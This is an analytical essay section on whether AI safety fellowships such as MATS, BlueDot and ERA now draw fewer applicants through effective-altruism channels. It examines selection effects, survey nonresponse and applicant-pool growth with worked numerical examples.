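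The sources of ERA's 31 fellows in 2023 roughly matched those of its applications, which seems to contradict BlueDot's experience.

Only a large difference would show up in a group that small. If half of ERA's applications had come from sources whose applicants were four times as likely to get in as others, those sources would have supplied about 25 of the fellows, instead of the 15 or 16 expected at equal acceptance rates, and ERA would almost certainly have noticed. If those applicants were only 1.4 times as likely to get in, as with BlueDot's recommendations, the sources would have supplied about 18, which could easily happen by chance.

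ERA's result is therefore good evidence against a four-to-one gap between its largest sources, but it doesn't show that admission had no effect. The two programs may also have had different mixes of applicants. ERA's most common sources were personal connections and EA, which may have brought in quite similar people. BlueDot's lowest acceptance rates were for an advertising campaign and a YouTube channel, which both reach many people who know little about the field.

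#### Selective programs and returning applicants

The more selective a program is, the less its fellows reveal about its applicants. In 2022 BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for its alignment course and made 342 offers. If half of the applicants had come through EA, that half would have received between 34% and 66% of the offers, however biased the selection. MATS had 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made 126 offers, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. If half of those applicants had come through EA, that half could have received anywhere from none to all of the offers.

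MATS's data also show that returning applicants' share of the pool grew from stage to stage. They made up 26% of the people who applied for summer 2026, 35% of the 791 people MATS analyzed at the final stage of its largest track, empirical research, and 46% of everyone a research stream ranked. MATS suggests that people who have made little progress since their last rejection may not apply again, while those who do may have thought more about AI safety or know how to write a better application.

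Because returning applicants did better, EA's share could be higher among ranked applicants than in the whole pool without any preference for EA. In the earlier hypothetical, 30% of returning applicants and 10% of first-timers name an EA channel, giving 15% for the whole pool. If how applicants heard of the fellowship made no further difference to their chances, EA's share of the ranked applicants would be 19%.

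Ranked applicants were also more likely to have contacts in the field. Of the 1,791 applicants for whom MATS could classify at least one referee, 14% had a referee at an AI safety organization, compared with 26% of the ranked applicants with a classified referee. A survey of MATS fellows would therefore probably find a higher proportion with contacts in AI safety than a survey of applicants, though these figures don't show how many of those contacts were in EA.

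### Who answers later surveys

Some fellows don't answer surveys after the program, which further narrows the group counted. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs and got answers from 72 people, or 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. The published results don't include referral sources. If, for example, 29 of the 72 had said they came through EA, that would have been 40% of respondents, but the share of all alumni could have been anywhere from 18%, if none of the nonrespondents had come through EA, to 73%, if all of them had.

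The extremes are unlikely, but people who feel attached to an institution are more likely to answer its surveys. According to Pomona College's *Alumni and Family Attitude Survey FAQ*, 19% of current donors replied to one survey, compared with 3% of people who had never given. MATS alumni are a different group, but someone who came to MATS through EA and stayed in touch with friends there might be more willing to reply than someone who saw an advertisement and later left the field. For a similar reason, MATS advises treating its 2025 alumni survey as an upper bound on the program's impact.

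BlueDot partly got around this problem when it wanted to learn what people on its 2022 course had gone on to do. It sent a survey and also looked up each person online. This works for jobs, which people list on LinkedIn, but hardly anyone's profile says how they heard of a course.

Programs can do better with referral sources, because they already hold every fellow's application. They could compare the referral sources that survey respondents and non-respondents gave when they applied. If 40% of respondents and 20% of non-respondents had named an EA channel, the program would know that its survey overrepresented people who came through EA channels, and by how much.

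### When a biased figure can still show a trend

The best reply to the worry about selection is that a biased figure can still measure change if the bias is stable. If a program favors applicants from EA channels to the same degree every year, a fall in EA's share of fellows means that EA's share of applicants has fallen too.

The important quantity is how many times as likely the program is to accept an applicant from an EA channel as one from elsewhere. Call this *w*, and let *p* be EA's share of applicants. EA's share of accepted fellows is then *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*). The table shows the result for two values of *w*:

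| EA's share of applicants | Share of fellows if *w* = 4 | Share of fellows if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 67% |
| 35% | 68% | 52% |
| 20% | 50% | 33% |

Within either column, EA's share of fellows falls whenever its share of applicants falls, though not always by the same amount. But if *w* drops from 4 to 2 while EA's share of applicants stays at 50%, its share of fellows drops from 80% to 67%, and the program appears to be moving away from EA even though its applicants haven't changed. A rise in *w* can also hide a fall in EA's share of applicants. If that share goes from 50% to 35% while *w* rises from 2 to 4, EA's share of fellows goes from 67% to 68%.

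The same formula works for optional questions and alumni surveys if *w* is how many times as likely people from EA channels are to answer as people from other channels. A change in the overall admission or response rate doesn't matter if *w* stays the same, as it would if a program accepted half as many applicants from every source. In practice, greater selectivity may well increase *w*, because a small average difference between two groups can become a large one among the very best candidates.

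There is good reason to doubt that *w* has been stable at the programs with published data. MATS used to let each research stream review its own applicants. It partly centralized the process for its ninth cohort, and for the tenth, in summer 2026, it had an AI system screen and score applications before the streams saw them. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose from 878 for the seventh cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, so the applicants may have changed as well. Before comparing fellows across those cohorts, MATS would have to check whether applicants from each source still had the same relative chances of admission.

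At BlueDot, LinkedIn applicants' chances of admission relative to others seem to have improved within months. LinkedIn advertisements had the lowest acceptance rate of any source in March 2024, but after BlueDot changed its advertising, it found that applicants from LinkedIn for the June course were slightly stronger than the rest. Jones also planned to give priority to PhD students, continue to favor professionals over undergraduates, and consider writing quality in borderline cases. Any of these changes could affect some sources more than others.

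Admission decisions don't affect a trend among applicants, but outreach does. To tell whether interest had changed, a program would need to keep advertising to similar audiences with similar effort, or at least record what it changed. If it doubled its spending on LinkedIn and EA's share of applicants fell, the fall would be real, but it wouldn't show that people in EA had become less interested or that outsiders had become more interested.

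If programs published each source's share of applicants and of accepted fellows every round, readcould calculate *w* and check whether admission was stable. Even without those figures, a large enough fall in EA's share of fellows would be hard to explain by selection alone. If half of a program's applicants came through EA channels every year, *w* would have to fall from 4 to 0.25 for EA's share of fellows to drop from 80% to 20%, meaning the program went from strongly favoring those applicants to disfavoring them just as strongly.

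## Whether the figures show a shift

People who say AI safety fellowships have moved away from EA could mean that EA-linked channels bring in a smaller share of applicants, that those channels bring in fewer applicants, or that fewer fellows had ties to EA before they applied.

EA's share of referrals, the number of applicants it refers, and the number of fellows with ties to it can each fall without the others. If a program finds 1,000 new applicants on X, EA's share falls even if EA groups send as many people as before. If an EA group closes and its former members hear about the program from colleagues instead, EA's share and number both fall, but the program may have just as many fellows with ties to EA. And if 80,000 Hours sends the same number of applicants every year, but more of them come from a YouTube audience with little interest in EA, fewer fellows will have ties to EA while the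 referral figures stay the same.

"Fewer fellows" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a smaller number or a smaller share, and programs have grown. MATS had 60 fellows in summer 2023 and now has about 120. If, for example, 45 of the 60 had ties to EA and 60 of the 120 do now, the number would have risen by a third while the share fell from 75% to 50%.

### How much MATS has grown

Turning a share of applicants into a number requires the size of the pool, which MATS has published for seven rounds in a row:

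| Round | Total | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | Applicants |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | Applicants |
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 1,184 | Completed applications |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | 878 | Completed applications |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 1,454 | Completed applications |
| Winter 2025–26 (9.0) | 1,296 | Completed applications |
| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 2,210 | Completed applications |

The total fell three times, each time from a summer round to the following winter round. Each round was larger than the same season's round a year earlier, so the dips look seasonal.

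The totals may not all measure the same thing. Rocket and colleagues counted "applicants" for summer 2023, as MATS did for the following winter, but MATS counted completed applications for the later rounds. The total nearly tripled in the same round that the unit changed. In summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who entered the first stage but about 7% of those who completed every stage, so the choice of unit makes a large difference. If the 1,454 were the people who completed every stage, roughly 2,400 must have started, which is more than the 2,210 who completed an application for summer 2026.

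Applications probably also became easier to complete. In 2025, MATS applicants had to complete a general application and apply to at least one research stream. For summer 2026, MATS shortened the general application so that most people could finish it in one or two hours, and applicants chose their streams only after two rounds of screening (MATS, 2026).

Even so, much of the growth is probably real. In summer 2026, 1,791 applicants got far enough to name a referee whom MATS could classify, more than the number who completed an application in any earlier round. Repeat applicants don't explain the growth either, since 1,633 people applied to MATS for the first time that summer, nearly four times the entire pool for winter 2023–24.

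With growth on this scale, EA's share can fall sharply even if the number of EA-linked applicants stays the same. If 250 people had applied through EA-linked channels in both winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, they would have been 58% of the 429 applicants in the earlier round and 11% of the 2,210 in the later one. To keep a 58% share, almost 1,300 people would have had to apply through those channels in summer 2026.

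The number of EA-linked applicants to MATS would have fallen between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026 only if EA's share of applicants had dropped by more than four-fifths. For example, if the share had dropped from 50% to 15%, the number would still have risen from about 215 to about 330. None of the published referral figures comes close to showing a drop that large, so there is very little support for the claim that EA now sends MATS fewer people.

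### The argument from MATS's two results

The obvious way to argue that EA's share has fallen is to compare MATS's results from 2023 and 2024. In May 2023 MATS wrote that its participants generally came from the AI safety and EA communities. In Kidd's ranking, probably from late 2024, personal recommendations, X posts and AI Safety Fundamentals courses came first, and none of the six sources was EA by name. EA must therefore have become less important. The argument needs four premises:

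1. The two questions were comparable.
2. The two groups of people were comparable.
3. The channels that rose are independent of EA.
4. The change did not come from new advertising.

#### Were the questions comparable?

In 2023 MATS asked applicants "How did you hear about us?" Kidd didn't give the wording of the later question or say whether applicants could choose more than one answer, though it may well have been the same question. The larger problem is that MATS published one set of answers as a chart, with no percentages in the text, and the other as a ranking. Showing that a channel rose would require finding it in both sets and comparing its share.

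X is the only channel with reasonably good evidence of a rise. In May 2023, MATS had just started posting there and had not yet seen many applicants from it, but X posts came second in Kidd's later ranking. Personal recommendations may not have risen, because word of mouth already came first when MATS listed its main ways of advertising in 2023.

It is just as hard to show that EA's share fell. Kidd listed only the six "dominant" sources, so EA could have come seventh. If MATS counted each applicant once and had a single EA category, that category could have had up to 14% of applicants without making the list. If MATS had separate categories for the EA Forum, EA groups and EA conferences, each could have had up to 11%, for a total of 33%. Shares that high are unlikely, because the six listed sources and the three EA ones would all have to be the same size. But a narrow count of 10% or 15%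 would easily fit the ranking.

#### Were the groups comparable?

This premise is the weakest because the 2023 chart covers people who filled in a one-minute form to get updates, while the ranking covers people who applied. That difference could make EA's share appear to fall within a single round. For example, 400 people might fill in an interest form in the spring, 240 of them after hearing of the program through EA. If all 400 apply a few weeks later, along with 400 others who never saw the form but found the program through a post on X shortly before the deadline, EA's share is 60% on the form and 30% among applicants.

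The 2023 chart could also understate EA's share of that summer's applicants, which would make the true fall larger than the comparison suggests. Someone who spends a minute on an interest form may be less committed than someone who finishes a long application, and people with ties to EA may be more likely to finish. MATS said in 2023 that it would publish updated applicant statistics after applications closed. A breakdown of the 461 applicants by source would have shown EA's share for that round, but MATS doesn't seem to have published one.

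#### Are the channels that rose independent of EA?

The top three sources in Kidd's ranking can all have EA ties. A friend who recommends a program may be in EA, and AI Safety Fundamentals began in an EA group. An X post doesn't count as an EA channel just because its author has EA ties, but it may still not be independent of EA. Kidd, for example, organized the EA group at the University of Queensland from 2017 to 2021. An engineer who applies to MATS after seeing Kidd's post about it on X may know nothing about EA, but would have heard of the program from a former EA organizer.

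Some people in EA have also wanted AI outreach to leave out the movement's name. *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* reports that people invited to a meeting of EA leaders strongly agreed that most AI outreach should avoid presenting EA ideas or assuming EA frameworks, and that top universities should have separate EA and AI groups. If their organizations acted on this, a student could hear of a fellowship from an AI safety group that people in EA had set up, and have no reason to write "EA" on the form. EA's recorded share would then fall partly because people in EA had planned it. The survey doesn't show how much outreach changed. If the policy worked as intended, it would also have brought in people with no ties to the movement, which would be a real shift among fellows.

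#### Did new advertising cause the change?

MATS was advertising more widely by late 2024 than it had been before 2023, so new advertising must explain much of any rise in X posts. It probably does not explain all of the growth in the applicant pool. Taking the totals at face value, MATS had 417 more applicants in the 7.0 round than in summer 2023. If all 417 came from X, personal recommendations, which ranked higher, must have brought in at least 417 too. That would leave at most 44 applicants for the courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours, student groups and everything else combined.

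"X posts" also covers more than advertising. MATS had 15 mentors in summer 2023 and now has about 100, many with their own followers. A mentor who announces an opening is advertising in one sense, but MATS doesn't pay for the post or choose who sees it.

EA's share of applicants would still have fallen if advertising caused the change. Whether advertising was the cause matters for the stronger claim that outsiders have become more interested in AI safety without any extra effort to reach them.

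MATS's two results can't establish that EA's share fell, because there is so much doubt about the groups and the channels. They do support the smaller claim that, within about 18 months, X went from a channel MATS had barely tried to one of its two largest sources of applicants.

### The case for a real shift

The growth in applicants is a better argument for a shift than the comparison of the chart with the ranking. If MATS's totals are roughly comparable, its pool grew about fivefold between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026. The channels in the narrow count (the EA Forum, EA groups and EA conferences) would have had to send about five times as many applicants to keep their share. That seems unlikely, especially since MATS was advertising to people outside the movement and AI was constantly in the news.

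The argument is weaker for the wide count, because some of the channels it adds have also grown quickly and could have kept up with MATS's growth. BlueDot trained nearly four times as many people in 2024 as in 2023, and 80,000 Hours now reaches millions on YouTube.

MATS's applicants also seem to have become more senior for a while. Its table shows that from the sixth cohort to the ninth, the share with a doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28% and the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%, although MATS describes a slow trend toward applicants with fewer formal credentials. The doctoral share then apparently dropped to 8% for the tenth cohort, but the levels listed for that cohort add up to only 75%, so MATS probably recorded education differently.

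The rise to 28%, from about 240 applicants to about 360, fits the idea that MATS was reaching researchers who had never been part of a student club. But a doctorate is poor evidence about whether someone has been involved in EA. Kidd, for example, has a PhD in physics and organized an EA group at university.

There are some more direct signs that outreach now reaches people outside the field. *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* (2026) describes a post that an EA organizer in San Francisco, a former Google employee, wrote in May 2026 to encourage people who had lost their jobs to consider AI safety. Within a day, 27 people had booked calls. BlueDot then gave the organizer a small grant to run the post as an advertisement, and LinkedIn displayed it about 118,000 times.

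The organizer had expected callers to be convinced already that AI safety mattered, but many needed an introduction to the field. Some who had worked in trust and safety, the part of a technology company that deals with abuse and harmful content, assumed that AI safety was the same kind of work. An EA meeting would probably not have reached newcomers like these.

The post shows that such people exist and that some of them will respond, but not that many of them go on to fellowships. About five people who credited the post applied to BlueDot, and the organizer had not set up link tracking to see where the others went. The post is also hard to classify as an EA or non-EA channel, because an EA organizer wrote it, but an applicant who saw it would write "LinkedIn" on a form and might never have heard of EA.

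The Lateral Workshop's 700 or more applications are evidence of demand on a larger scale. Jacob found that most of the unsuccessful applicants had not absorbed the field's priorities. People with years in EA or AI safety groups presumably would have, so many of these applicants were probably new to the field. Because these likely newcomers were turned down, the workshop is much weaker evidence that outsiders get in.

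Fellowships at AI companies give outsiders another way into AI safety. *Programs Directory*, an online guide to fellowships, says that Anthropic's program expects strong technical applicants with a real portfolio of research or engineering, and lists cohorts that began in May and July 2026. An engineer can build such a portfolio at an ordinary technology company, and can hear of Anthropic without knowing anyone in AI safety. If many of the fellows were such engineers, the field could be moving away from EA even if MATS were not. But Anthropic has not published how its applicants heard of the program, and someone who has just finished MATS would also have a suitable portfolio.

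### The case for continuity

Personal recommendations were a leading source of applicants at both ERA and MATS, and they tend to keep a program recruiting from the network it started with. MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, and its early participants came from the AI safety and EA communities. When those participants tell their friends to apply, some of those friends will be from the same communities.

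The network widens over time because alumni get jobs and recommend MATS to colleagues as well as old friends. In a hypothetical program, 80 of the first 100 alumni are in EA, and each alum persuades one person to apply. Alumni in EA choose someone else in EA 70% of the time, and other alumni choose someone in EA 20% of the time. Of the 100 new applicants, 60 would be in EA. If each of those 100 applicants persuaded one more person at the same rates, 50 of the next 100 would be in EA. EA's share would have fallen from 80%, but the movement would still supply half the applicants, and they might all write "a friend" when asked how they heard of the program.

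Programs also continue to look for people with some experience in the field. ML4Good (2026), which runs short bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, asks for applicants who have taken a first step into AI safety, such as completing a BlueDot or university course or attending a local university group's events. Someone new to the field would therefore have a reason to take BlueDot's course before applying, and might then name BlueDot on the form. However, the notice describes only the applicants ML4Good wants, and a university course may have nothing to do with EA.

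In *Lateral Workshop Applications*, Jacob gives rejected applicants similar advice, with a long list of places to go next that includes 80,000 Hours' career advising, several BlueDot programs, SPAR and EAG New York. EAG (Effective Altruism Global) is the movement's main conference series, but Jacob describes the New York event only as a large gathering for AI safety and other high-impact causes. A professional could follow this advice, meet someone from MATS at the conference and apply the next year. They would then have a tie to EA that they didn't have when they first became interested in AI safety. Jacob doesn't know how many applicants will follow the advice.

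There is hardly any evidence on whether the fellows have changed. Someone who took part in MATS in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 recalled that few people in either cohort were intensely focused on existential risk from AI. That casts some doubt on the idea that the early cohorts were mostly committed believers who have since been replaced by ordinary engineers. But this is one person's impression of two cohorts, and how much fellows worry about AI is not a reliable sign of whether they are in EA.

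Even the LinkedIn post provides some evidence for continuity. After about 11 calls, the organizer picked out two people as the best prospects, and neither was new to AI safety. One, a senior professional in Berkeley, had already come across it in a book, article or video. The other, in London, was already applying for roles through 80,000 Hours. The organizer advised the person in London to sign up for coaching from EA UK and apply to a bootcamp run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. If that person does both and later applies for a fellowship, "LinkedIn", "80,000 Hours" and "EA UK" could all be truthful answers to "How did you hear about us?"
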